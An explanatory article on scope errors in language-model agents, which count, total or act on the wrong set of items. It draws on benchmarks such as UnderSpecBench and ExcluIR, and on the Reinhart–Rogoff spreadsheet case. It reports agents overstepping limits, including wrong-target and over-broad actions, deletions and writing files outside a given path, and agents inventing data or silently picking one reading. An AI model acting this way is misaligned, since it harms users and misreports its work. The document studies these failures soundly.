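# Scope mis-specification in agent tasks: the right method applied to the wrong data

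## What a scope error is

A language-model agent works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, code or file access. People often ask agents to work on a collection, for example to count the contracts that expire this year or total one department's invoices. The agent must first decide which items belong to the collection, and it may get this wrong but do the rest correctly. A scope error (short for scope mis-specification) is a wrong or unreliable result that comes from applying the right operation to the wrong set of items. Researchers have no settled name for it. Their knowledge of it comes from studies of spreadsheets, databases, document search, agent memory and underspecified instructions, and many of those studies were designed to answer other questions.

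In an invented example, a report has 14 tables in its body and 9 in its appendices. One of the body tables is inside a text box and another runs over two pages. The task is "How many tables does the report contain, excluding the appendices?" The right answer is 14. An agent that finds every table and counts each one once answers 23. It counts correctly, but it includes the nine appendix tables, which the requester had ruled out.

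The 14 body tables are the intended set, the items the requester meant the operation to cover. The 23 tables are the used set, the items the agent's operation actually covered. The input boundary, or scope, separates the material a task is about from everything else the agent can read. Here the agent drew it around the whole file.

### The notation

A short formula keeps the parts of such a task separate:

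answer = g(S), where S = {x in I : φ(x) = 1}

I is the stated range, the part of the material where the agent should look. The selection rule φ gives 1 for an item that belongs and 0 for one that does not. S is the set of items in I that pass this test, and g is the operation on them, such as counting, summing, listing or comparing. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition for questions about an agent's own history. In the example, I should be the pages of the body, φ is "this item is a table" and g is counting. The agent had the right φ and g but used the whole file as I.

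A scope error occurs when g is right but I or φ is wrong. The split between I and φ is partly arbitrary, because the same exclusion can go in either. For example, "search only the body" and "search everything, but keep a table only if it lies outside the appendices" select the same 14 tables. The split still helps to locate a fault. An agent that restricts itself to the body and then searches for lines beginning with the word "Table" has the right I, but its φ is wrong if the table in the text box has no caption, because the search will miss that table.

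Both I and φ refer to what the agent actually ran, even if its plan says something different. An agent may write "body only" in its plan and then pass the whole file to a counting script. The plan is right, but the used set has 23 members, so the answer is as wrong as before.

### Three ways for a set to be wrong

Over-inclusion means the agent uses items from outside the intended set, as with the nine appendix tables. Under-inclusion means it leaves out items that belong to the intended set. An agent can also substitute a similar set for the right one, for example by counting the tables in last year's edition, or by reading the exclusion backwards and counting only the appendices. Substitution combines over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and in the extreme case the used and intended sets have no items in common.

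Two measures from information retrieval, the study of search systems, put numbers on this. As the textbook section *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* defines it, precision is the fraction of the retrieved items that are relevant. Recall is the fraction of the relevant items that the system retrieved. For a scope error, "retrieved" becomes "in the used set" and "relevant" becomes "in the intended set". The answer 23 then has a precision of 14/23, about 61%, and a recall of 14/14, or 100%. Other ways of getting the boundary wrong give other pairs:

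| What the agent counted | Answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tables in the file | 23 | 14/23 | 14/14 |
| Body tables except the one in the text box | 13 | 13/13 | 13/14 |
| Appendix tables only | 9 | 0/9 | 0/14 |
| Body tables without the one in the text box, with the two-page table counted as two | 14 | 13/14 | 13/14 |

The last row shows why the definition includes the word "unreliable". The agent missed one table and counted the two halves of another as separate tables, so the errors cancelled and the total was correct. The same procedure would fail on a report with a slightly different layout. An agent that ignores the appendix exclusion also gets the right total by luck when the appendices contain no tables.

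The two fractions and the size of the set determine how far off a count is, because each item adds one. The error in a sum or an average also depends on the items' values, since one missing invoice may be for ten dollars or for half the year's spending.

*DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis agents, reports a case of under-inclusion. The agent filtered records by a structured column for education requirements and left out two other data sources that the correct method also used. It analysed 9,073 records, while the correct sample had 11,838. If all 9,073 belonged in the sample, precision was 100% and recall about 77%. The benchmark's case study calls the sample biased as well as incomplete, and treats all of the later analysis as invalid. Bias is the more serious problem, because records that mention a requirement only in free text may well differ from those that list it in the column,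 and leaving them out would then skew the results. This single case doesn't show how often agents make the same error.

### Errors of other kinds

Many wrong answers are not scope errors. If the agent picks out the 14 body tables but miscounts them as 15, it has chosen the right set and the right operation but made an arithmetic slip. If it picks out the same 14 tables but reports how many pages they fill, it has the right set but the wrong operation.

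*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions from databases, gives an example of a wrong operation, which produces a wrong result even when the data is right. The task required the average of all review ratings for the books from a decade. The agent planned to average each book's ratings first and then average those averages, which gives a book with two reviews as much weight as a book with two thousand.

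Two of that benchmark's creators read 30 failed runs on a book-review dataset and identified five kinds of failure, and a language model then checked failed runs for each kind. The kinds included an incorrect plan, incorrect implementation, and incorrect data selection, such as looking for a book's language in the description column when the details column holds it. Incorrect data selection was rare, and the benchmark's paper concludes that agents generally find the right tables and columns but go wrong in deciding what to compute or in computing it. This is evidence against any claim that agents constantly look in the wrong place, but it concerns a related error rather than scope error itself. An agent can query the right column with a filter that lets the wrong rows through, and the benchmark's definitions seem to put many such cases under the plan or the implementation.

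Whether an implementation bug causes a scope error can depend on how the agent uses the output. In one of the benchmark's examples of incorrect implementation, a text pattern meant to extract the publication year from a book's details instead matched part of the ISBN, the identification number printed on books. This is just an extraction bug if the agent only had to report the year, but if it used the year to decide which books fall in a decade, the bug puts books into the wrong set. That is a scope error by the definition used here, regardless of what the agent had planned.

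Inventing data is a separate error. *Agents' Last Exam*, a 2026 benchmark, describes it for a classifier as the agent making up data or results instead of computing them. An agent that never opens the report and answers "14" because that sounds plausible has no used set, so precision and recall do not apply.

In security testing, "scope" means what an agent is permitted to access and do. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent keeps away from systems and actions that its client has forbidden. The agent that counted the appendix tables made a different kind of error, because it was free to read every page of the file.

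Published lists of agent errors seldom make these same distinctions. *Agents' Last Exam* puts violated task constraints and fundamentally wrong methods in one category, "Wrong Strategy", so an agent that counted the appendices could get the same label as one that counted figures instead of tables. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which covers long data-analysis tasks, groups a misunderstood "population scope" with misread metrics and field meanings, as errors of statistical or domain reasoning that can occur even when the code runs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a category named "candidate scope error". The categories overlap so little that adding up the figures from such benchmarks would not show how common scope errors are.

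### Whose mistake it is

In "scope mis-specification", the agent incorrectly specifies its own input, such as the page range it passes to a tool or the filter it writes into a query. In machine learning, "mis-specification" more often means that a human designer wrote down a goal badly. Here the agent can specify the wrong input even when the request is clear, as it did with the 23 tables.

How much the agent is to blame depends on what the requester gave it to work with. In the example, the requester stated the boundary and the agent ignored it, so the requester should not have had to reword the request.

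Suppose instead that the request had been only "How many tables does the report contain?", and that it came from an editor whose publisher limits the number of tables in the main text. Everyone in her office leaves appendices out of such counts. The answer 23 is wrong for her purpose, although her request didn't rule it out, because she relied on that convention without stating it. She is partly at fault, but the agent's share of the fault grows if the convention is widely known or the agent could easily have looked it up, for instance in a style guide in the same folder.

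A request can also have two reasonable readings. Suppose the report has an annex with three tables between the body and the appendices. A careful colleague who reads "excluding the appendices" could leave out the annex and answer 14, or include it and answer 17, and could defend either answer. If the requester meant 14, then 17 is still a scope error because it counts tables the requester didn't intend to include, but it would be odd to call it careless. It would be fair to fault the agent for answering only "17", since that hides the choice it made. Answering "17, counting the annex" would let the requester correct the error quickly.

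A benchmark that compares each answer with one reference answer scores all of these as the same failure, but they have different remedies. An agent that ignores clear exclusions needs to follow instructions better, while an agent that misses an unstated convention may only need the convention spelled out in the request. A failure rate that combines these cases is therefore a poor guide to what should change.

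### The same error in a spreadsheet

People make scope errors too, and economics has a famous one. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard University published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted the yearly data of 20 advanced economies into four bands by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP) and compared average growth between the bands. For 1946 to 2009 they reported mean growth of 2.8% to 4.1% in the three lower bands and −0.1% in the band above 90%. A US federal budget plan that passed the House of Representatives cited the article as its only evidence on how high public debt affects growth.

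Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, tried to reproduce these numbers from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had put online, and could not. They then asked the two economists for the working spreadsheet and found the error there. The formulas for the postwar means and medians covered lines 30 to 44, but the data ran from line 30 to line 49. The calculation therefore left out the first five countries of the sample in alphabetical order: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

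In the notation above, g was right as far as this fault goes, since the formula computed the average its makers had chosen. The range, I, stopped five rows short. Every row in the average belonged there, so precision was 100%, but the average included only 15 of the 20 countries, so recall was 75%. The people who wrote the formula knew where the boundary was, because they had chosen the 20 countries themselves.

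For the band above 90%, recall can be measured more finely by counting country-years (one country's data for one year). The full data contain 110 in this band. The range error alone removes 25 for Belgium and 5 each for Australia and Canada, but none for Austria or Denmark, which had no years in the band. That leaves 75 of 110, a recall of 68%. But Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet already left out some early postwar years for three countries, so their working set had only 96 country-years in the band. The faulty formula covered 71 of those, a recall of 74%. The formula's recall therefore depends on which set is taken as the intended one.

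The spreadsheet range error was a fairly small part of why the −0.1% figure collapsed, though popular accounts often blame it for the whole collapse. Herndon and colleagues calculated each factor separately. With all the data, and each country-year weighted equally, mean growth at debt above 90% of GDP is 2.2%. The range error alone lowers this to 1.9%, as do the missing postwar years alone and Reinhart and Rogoff's country weighting alone. Together, the factors lower the mean by more than the sum of their separate effects. The missing years and country weighting combined give 0.3% without the range error. Adding the range error gives 0.0%, and a small copying error accounts for the last 0.1 points. The range error lowers the mean by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on which of the other two factors are present. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, put its effect at 0.3 points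 under their own method.

The other two factors are different in kind. The weighting is a question about g. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries, so New Zealand's single year at −7.6% counted for as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years at an average of 2.4%. The choice is between the same two operations as with the book ratings, but here we have no reference answer to show which is correct. Herndon and colleagues objected that Reinhart and Rogoff had given no reason for their choice, but acknowledged that successive years in one country may be too alike for 19 of them to deserve 19 times the weight. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics*, immediately accepted the calculation error but rejected the charge of unconventional weighting.

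Reinhart and Rogoff rejected the charge of "selective exclusion" just as firmly. They pointed to Spain, whose figures for the 1960s they had deliberately left out because the sources disagreed, although including them would have strengthened their result. This dispute is about the intended set itself. If a researcher leaves years out on purpose, the used set matches the intended set, so the omission is not a scope error, even if critics think it was a bad choice.

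New Zealand is harder to classify. In the errata, Reinhart and Rogoff described adding its figures for 1948 and 1949 as a coding correction, which suggests that they had meant to include those years all along. If so, this part of the "selective exclusion" was under-inclusion after all. It also had a larger effect than the omission of five whole countries. Restoring those countries raised the mean for the top band from 0.0% to 0.3%, and the New Zealand corrections then raised it to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two growth series the economists used for that country.

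## When the task does not state the boundary

People usually leave the boundary out of a request. A sales manager who asks how many of "all customers" complained this year means her own firm's customers, and perhaps only those in her region. She doesn't say so because a colleague would know. Similarly, someone who says "every table" relies on the context to show which tables they mean.

Philosophers of language call this quantifier domain restriction. A quantifier is a word such as "every", "all" or "most", and its domain is the set of things it ranges over. Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó analysed the problem in a 2000 paper, reprinted in Stanley's *Language in Context* (2007). Their example is "Every bottle is empty." A speaker who says this probably means the bottles in the room, or the ones somebody bought recently, rather than every bottle in the universe. The same sentence makes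 different claims on different occasions, so its words and grammar alone can't determine which bottles she means.

*Reply To Bach And Neale* (2000) summarises Stanley and Szabó's answer, which is that nouns always come with a domain index. The index works like a blank that the context fills with a set. If the context supplies the set of things in the room, "every bottle" covers every bottle in the room. In the earlier notation, the noun gives φ and the context gives I. Other theorists attach the blank to "every" instead of "bottle", but on either view the listener has to find a set that no word in the sentence names.

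The two philosophers also separate a descriptive problem from a foundational one. The descriptive problem is what a sentence means once we know which features of the context matter. The foundational problem is what in the context makes one set the right one. They were writing about conversation between people, but an agent faces a practical version of the foundational problem. It may have only a sentence and a folder of files to work from, without the view of the bottles that someone in the room would have.

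An unstated boundary is often harmless. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified only when its wording and the available context together do not determine a single interpretation, so the same words can be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. The editor's question about tables is clear to an agent that has read her publisher's style guide. In other cases, only the user can supply the missing fact. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for database questions, has a category for such facts, which include the user's department.

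When a database question doesn't state its scope, the answer can depend heavily on how the scope is read. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes 44 ambiguous questions, 15 of which concern the scope of a filter or an aggregation. "Single-bonded molecules", for instance, can mean molecules with at least one single bond or molecules whose bonds are all single. Another of the 44 refers to "Fresno schools", and Fresno is both a city and a county. In a similar case from *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026), a request to name the schools in Riverside returns 6 rows if the query filters on the district, 7 if it filters on the city and 60 if it filters on the county.

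Nobody seems to have measured how often real requests leave the boundary unstated. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of deep research agents, which search for documents, read them and write long reports with citations. The team collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and picked out those in which the researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 pairs of first and final wording, the final one added information. The first wording lacked scope, meaning limits such as a time period, place or population, in 45% of these pairs. Exact terminology was missing in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%. All these requests had already disappointed someone, so the 45% can't be applied to requests in general.

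### The default reading

An agent that meets such a gap usually settles on one reading and carries it out without mentioning the other. For database queries, *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (2026) traces this to a single step. A language model writes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two tables would both fit the question, it chooses between them at the token that names the table. One table has most of the probability at that token, and according to the paper the other reading will never appear, however often the model is sampled. That claim looks too strong for ambiguity in general. Xu and colleagues studied 55 requests with other kinds of open choice and found that five samples from one model contained both readings for up to 14 of them.

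The source of the default is less certain. Wen and colleagues tried to trace the words of each search query to the user's request, earlier searches or documents the agent had already retrieved. When they removed the scope from a request, more of the words had no visible source. They take this as a sign that the agent falls back on what it learned in training. That is plausible, but the count shows only that the words came from somewhere else. Xu and colleagues found that models mostly took the conventional reading on their own test requests about ties and counting. The preference reversed on real benchmark questions of the same types, so a user can't safely guess which reading a model took.

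Xu and colleagues' main experiment tested whether models report the choice. They wrote sets of three database requests that differed in only one phrase. One request asked for reading A, another asked for reading B, and the third specified neither. The prompt told the model to state any consequential assumption and to supply queries for other supported readings. On 204 such sets, four models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. When a model had answered both specific requests in a set correctly, it still returned both readings for the open one in only 15–58% of cases, depending on the model. The models mentioned that there was a choice in 38–70% of all sets. So they could usually compute the other reading but often left it out, despite the instruction to include it.

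Many of these choices concern the operation, such as whether to average within groups first, so the totals partly reflect a related error. Ties are closer to a scope error because the way they are handled determines what belongs in the set. For example, a list of the ten largest districts may or may not include a district that ties for tenth place. The models did worst on ties. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of the four overall, returned both readings for one of 22 tie requests, and no other model did so for more than one.

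The pattern also holds on AMBROSIA, an older benchmark from 2024 made up of questions that each have several valid database queries. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) sorts these questions into ambiguities of scope, attachment and vagueness. Scope here has its linguistic sense of whether a quantifier makes the query compute something once for a whole group or separately for each member. Even when Xu and colleagues' models could answer every clear version of a question, they gave all the readings of the ambiguous version only 12–28% of the time.

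A model that doesn't ask about an ambiguity may still recognise it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put 1,000 general-knowledge questions to ten models. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they nearly always did, and even the model that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the paper's title overstates what they know. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Two findings still matter for agents. Models asked even less often when the prompt included retrieved passages, and agents nearly always work with retrieved material. When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they named missing scope much less often than people did.

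Wen and colleagues measured how the default reading affects document research by removing scope limits from benchmark questions and grading the answers against the needs expressed in the full versions. For example, a question about home delivery of HIV drugs becomes much wider without the words "during the COVID-19 pandemic". For most of the agents and benchmarks, the answers met significantly fewer of those needs, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. A reader who checked the sources of such a report would find that they supported its claims, and could miss that they concerned the wrong years. No agent could have reliably recovered the deleted words, so the drop doesn't show that the agents were careless. It is fairer to criticize them for not mentioning the gap, since most often they showed no sign of having noticed it.

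### UnderSpecBench: guessing what to act on

The most detailed experiment on vague instructions, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns actions. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of tasks in running and updating software, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository or restarting a service. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

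Within each family, the environment, tools and correct action stay the same, and only the instruction varies, along three axes. Intent clarity has four levels, from an explicit action to vague wording that also suggests a live system. Target certainty also has four, from a unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects. Blast radius has two levels, a contained setting and a shared one where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 2,208 prompts in total.

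The agents worked without asking permission for individual steps. Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model's commands and returns the results. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode. They also ran Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini in their developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex respectively. Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, so the results may not describe the strongest agents of late 2026.

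After each run, a fixed script compared the environment before and after. It recorded Wrong Target if the agent had acted on any object other than the intended one, and OverScope if the agent had done more than the minimum the task required, for example by using a needlessly broad command. A run could receive both labels. It counted as a Safe Success if the agent performed the intended action with neither fault.

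The agent crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted, depending on the configuration. The paper's abstract gives this range for "runs" without that restriction. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%.

A vague target did far more harm than a vague intent. The table shows how the acted runs changed from the clearest level of each axis to the vaguest, or from the contained setting to the shared one:

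| Axis | Safe Success | Wrong Target | OverScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target certainty | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent clarity | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can infer. If only one object fits, the agent can work out what the user probably wants done, but if several fit, it picks a plausible one from the surroundings. Even when the instruction named a unique target, 31.4% of acted runs were OverScope, so vagueness about the target does not explain every case. The blast radius had almost no effect on whether the agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs in contained settings and 64.0% in shared ones.

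The kind of system mattered a great deal. On seven of the nine kinds in the benchmark, such as repositories and build files, OverScope rates ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. They reached 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues call these shared control planes, because an agent that changes a routing rule or an alert setting there can affect much more than the object in the request. They treat the 77.2% as a trend and not a precise estimate, because few task families lie behind it. (The paper puts the number at three in one place and lists seven in another.)

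These figures measure where agents act, not how often they count or total the wrong data. But in both kinds of task, the agent first has to decide what the request refers to, such as which branch is "the old branch" it was told to delete, or which invoices are "the old invoices" it was told to total. It is reasonable to expect agents to make similar guesses when totaling data, and the database experiments suggest the same. The result for shared control planes doesn't apply, because reading an extra worksheet doesn't change the workbook. Wrong totals are also harder to detect, because they don't leave a trace that a script can find, as wrong deletions do.

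### How often agents ask

In UnderSpecBench, Haiku stopped to ask for clarification in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. A vague intent had a less consistent effect, perhaps because a question like "Which of these four branches do you mean?" is easier to formulate than a general doubt about the purpose.

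The harness made a large difference for one model, Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex but in only 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex presents asking as an explicit option, and they recommend harnesses that do. But the model didn't take fewer wrong actions under Codex, where it asked more. It crossed a boundary in 32.6% of all runs under Codex and 32.2% under OpenCode, while its Safe Successes fell from 25.3% under OpenCode to 15.5% under Codex. The harnesses differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that asking was useless.

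Related studies agree that the usual fault is asking too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study of ten models that found an "under-clarification bias", which worsened as a conversation went on. It also cites a study that found agents inventing missing tool inputs instead of asking for them. If the missing input is a date range, the agent is inventing the boundary of the data.

### Who should supply the boundary

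One view is that the requester is responsible for stating the boundary, since she knows what she wants and can add a few words with little effort. Ji and colleagues call naming the exact target the easiest way for a user to influence the result, and Wen and colleagues also advise users to state the limits of their question. This advice assumes that the requester knows which limits need stating. Someone who hasn't opened the report doesn't know that it has an annex, and the three junior researchers added their missing limits only after an answer had shown them what was wrong. And if Stanley and Szabó are right that every ordinary noun phrase leaves something to context, no requester could state every boundary.

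Competent people don't always ask when a task leaves a gap. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a shared task rarely asked about ambiguous wording and instead acted on an assumption, though the unresolved ambiguity sometimes forced a clarification later. Language models sometimes did ask. The opposing view is that a competent assistant should notice the gap and ask, because the agent has usually opened the file and may be the first to learn about the annex.

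*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the replies add irrelevant material to what the model has to read. Simply telling a model to ask more doesn't fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They treat knowing when and how to ask as separate skills, and train both. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the reply to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve its use of tools.

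That rule is easier to apply when the agent can try out the readings first. Xu and colleagues took 664 ambiguous questions from BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, and ran both readings of each. The answer changed for 156 of them, or 23%. For the other 508, asking the user which reading she meant would not have changed the answer.

A rough calculation shows when asking the user is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the default reading gives a wrong answer, L the harm from that wrong answer and c the harm from interrupting the user. If the user's reply always settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when p × L > c. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either reading. If an agent asks about all 664 questions, p is 78/664, or about 12%, so asking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 8.5 times as much harm as an interruption. If the agent runs both readings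 and asks only about the 156 questions where the results differ, p is 50%, and asking is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as an interruption.

An agent that has run both readings could report both results. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method in which one call to the model lists the readings of a request and a separate call answers each. The user sees one answer with the alternatives beside it, and identical results appear only once. In simulated conversations, this took 35.0 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking the user to clarify on a set of AMBROSIA questions, one in five of which was ambiguous, and 40.8 fewer on the researchers' own requests. It also took fewer turns than giving a single answer. However, the simulated user always recognised the reading she had in mind, and a real user shown two averages may not know which she wanted. Even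 with the better of two models, the method found every reading for only 37 of 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, compared with 8 for a single answer.

Commercial database assistants mostly ask for clarification or give one answer. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when instructed to. When these products answer, they base the answer on one interpretation and state which one they used.

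The easiest remedy is to state the assumption, as in "17, counting the annex", but this doesn't make the answer itself any better. In three of Wen and colleagues' four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. This is probably because the gaps agents notice are the larger ones, which are also harder to fill by guessing. The scores measured only how well the answer met the original need, so they didn't include the benefit of letting the reader see the problem.

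Needless questions waste time, so an agent shouldn't have a general duty to ask, but the requester isn't solely responsible for making the scope clear. An agent that can see that two readings lead to different numbers has information she lacks, and it can tell her in a sentence. She still has to supply what no file contains, such as her department or the purpose of the count. For quick, read-only work, giving both results is usually better than asking. An agent can't do this with a deletion, because it can't carry out both readings and compare them. When each reading requires a long research report, producing both takes a lot of work, and asking one question before starting may save the requester from reading the wrong report and ordering another.

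## When an explicit exclusion is ignored

Stating the boundary doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to it. The agent that counted 23 tables had a clear instruction to leave out the appendices. An agent has to handle such an instruction correctly at five points in a run to follow it.

The agent must first understand the exclusion, including what counts as an appendix. It must then keep the exclusion in its working context, the text the model reads each time it produces a step. In a long run, the software around the model may replace older text with a summary such as "count the tables in the report", which omits the exclusion. Even if the original sentence remains, a hundred pages of report may follow it, and the model may give it little weight.

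Next, the agent has to apply the exclusion when it fetches material, by skipping the appendix pages or restricting its search. It may understand the exclusion and still write a faulty filter. It has to apply the exclusion again when it combines items. If it counts the tables chapter by chapter, for instance, it can mistakenly include the appendices by adding up every subtotal in its notes. Finally, it has to apply the exclusion in its answer. An agent that has correctly counted 14 tables can still fail here by reporting "23 tables, 9 of them in appendices".

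A search that returns too much is easier to correct than one that returns too little. An agent that fetches all 23 tables can still remove the nine excluded ones before it counts. But if its search skips a page of the body because the page mentions an appendix, filtering the results later can't recover the table on that page.

### Why search returns what the user excluded

Many agents find material with similarity-based search. An embedding model turns the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The search tool then scores each passage by how closely its vector matches the query's and returns the highest-scoring ones.

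*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) gives the example query "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport". Mentioning Dayton moves the query's vector closer to passages about Dayton, and embedding models don't reliably treat "without" as reversing that effect. A page about Dayton's airport can therefore score higher than it would if the user had never mentioned Dayton.

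Kim and colleagues measured the effect on 3,452 queries from *ExcluIR* (2024), a benchmark of requests that contain exclusions. Each query has one document that answers it and one about the excluded subject, in a collection of 90,406 documents. With four embedding models, the excluded document was among the top five results for 73–89% of queries. When GPT-4o mini, a small language model, rewrote each query without the exclusion, that fell to 27–35%, so naming an unwanted subject had made its document two to three times as likely to appear. The share of queries with the right document in the top five barely changed, from about 94% to 93%.

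The rewriting may have changed other words too. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) reports a stricter comparison on searches for sound clips that removed only the exclusion clause, so "male speech without a female voice" became "male speech". With all four models, including the clause reduced the gap in rank between the wanted clip and the excluded one.

Removing the clause doesn't always help much. Kim and colleagues also tested 323 questions containing a "not" from BoolQuestions, another dataset from 2024. The wrong passage was in the top five for 99–100% of the original questions and 89–91% of those rewritten without the clause. The collection held only 646 passages, so few other passages could push a closely related wrong one out of the top five. When the wanted and unwanted passages are about nearly the same thing, it is hard to separate them by similarity score, whatever the query mentions.

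Kim and colleagues' own remedy is to subtract the pull of the excluded subject:

score(d) = s(d, q) − β × s(d, q_trap)

Here s is the similarity between a document d and a query, q is the full request, q_trap is a short query for the excluded subject, such as "Dayton International Airport", and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.5, the excluded document was in the top five for 17–26% of the ExcluIR queries, and the right document was there for 92–93%. At β = 1, those figures fell to 3–4% and 78–83%. A strong penalty replaces over-inclusion with under-inclusion because it also pushes down right documents that mention the excluded subject in passing, such as a film page that lists an excluded actor. *CoDeR* (2026) also reports that penalising documents that break a constraint moves the first such document further down the results.

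These experiments mostly test excluding text by subject, but an instruction to skip the appendices excludes it by location. A passage about shipping costs in Appendix B may never contain the word "appendix", so a similarity penalty would leave it in place. The same penalty could lower the ranking of a page in the body that says "see Appendix B". To exclude text by location, an agent needs page numbers or section labels.

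### How far search models have come

*NevIR* (2023) was an early benchmark of negation in modern search models. It uses pairs of documents that differ as little as possible apart from a negation, with one query for each document. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and scores zero, which explains why many models did worse than chance. *ExcluIR* (2024) tests queries that contain exclusions. Models of several designs did badly on it, and training on such queries narrowed but did not close the gap to human performance.

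Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested newer models on the 2023 benchmark. Of the embedding models that give each text a single vector, only GritLM-7B beat chance, scoring 39.0%. Models that read the query and the document together did better, scoring up to 65.2%. Language models asked to rank the documents did best, with 70.1% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o3-mini, while people scored 100%. Reading both texts together takes much more computation, so in practice these models only reorder a short list produced by a faster search.

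Training on one of the two benchmarks improved results on the other for only one of the four models that van den Elsen and colleagues trained. Negation in a document and exclusion in a request therefore seem to be partly different problems, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval on about 63,000 pairs of documents, made by editing a claim into its opposite. Two recent embedding models scored the original above the edited version in 56% and 52% of the pairs they could compare. BM25, an old method based on matching words, did so in 69%, and in 84% when the edit was tiny. The paper concludes that the embedding models can't reliably tell the two versions apart. That is hard to infer from these scores, because the queries were general topics for which both versions counted as relevant,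 so neither order was more correct. BM25 may simply react more to changed words.

Agents have trouble searching within a stated boundary, even when they can search repeatedly and inspect what they find. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 1,111 requests for academic papers, 317 of which set explicit limits such as a field, task or family of models. On those 317, the best system found 19% of the right papers in its first 100 results, compared with 41% for the best system on requests about a particular method. These results don't show that agents ignore the limits, because only some of the limits are exclusions and the figures count missed papers but not wrongly included ones.

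### When irrelevant material is already in the context

Once a search returns an excluded passage, the model reads it, and the passage can influence every later step. If the agent counts with a script, the passage affects the count only if it is included in the script's input. But when the agent writes its answer from what it has read, it has to disregard the passage on its own, and nothing outside the model checks whether it did.

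*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 trajectories from the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), a benchmark of routine work with files, text, spreadsheet data and databases. The sample covers Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, with 30 runs per model on each of ten tasks. All three models ran without extended reasoning, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

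One task used a database with six tables, only three of which were needed. DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of its 30 runs, every time by multiplying the order amounts by a base price from an irrelevant table, although the amounts were already the revenue. The model chose the wrong operation rather than the wrong scope, but the extra table prompted the error. On a similar task with four spreadsheet files, three of them irrelevant, the same model succeeded in all 30 runs. Extra material is probably more dangerous when it looks like part of the calculation, as a price does beside an order. Roig suggests that models tend to use whatever information they are given.

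An agent can also act on new material instead of an instruction. In one run, Llama 4 Maverick looked up the software's current folder while trying to fix a mistake. It then began creating files there, although the task had given the full path of a different folder.

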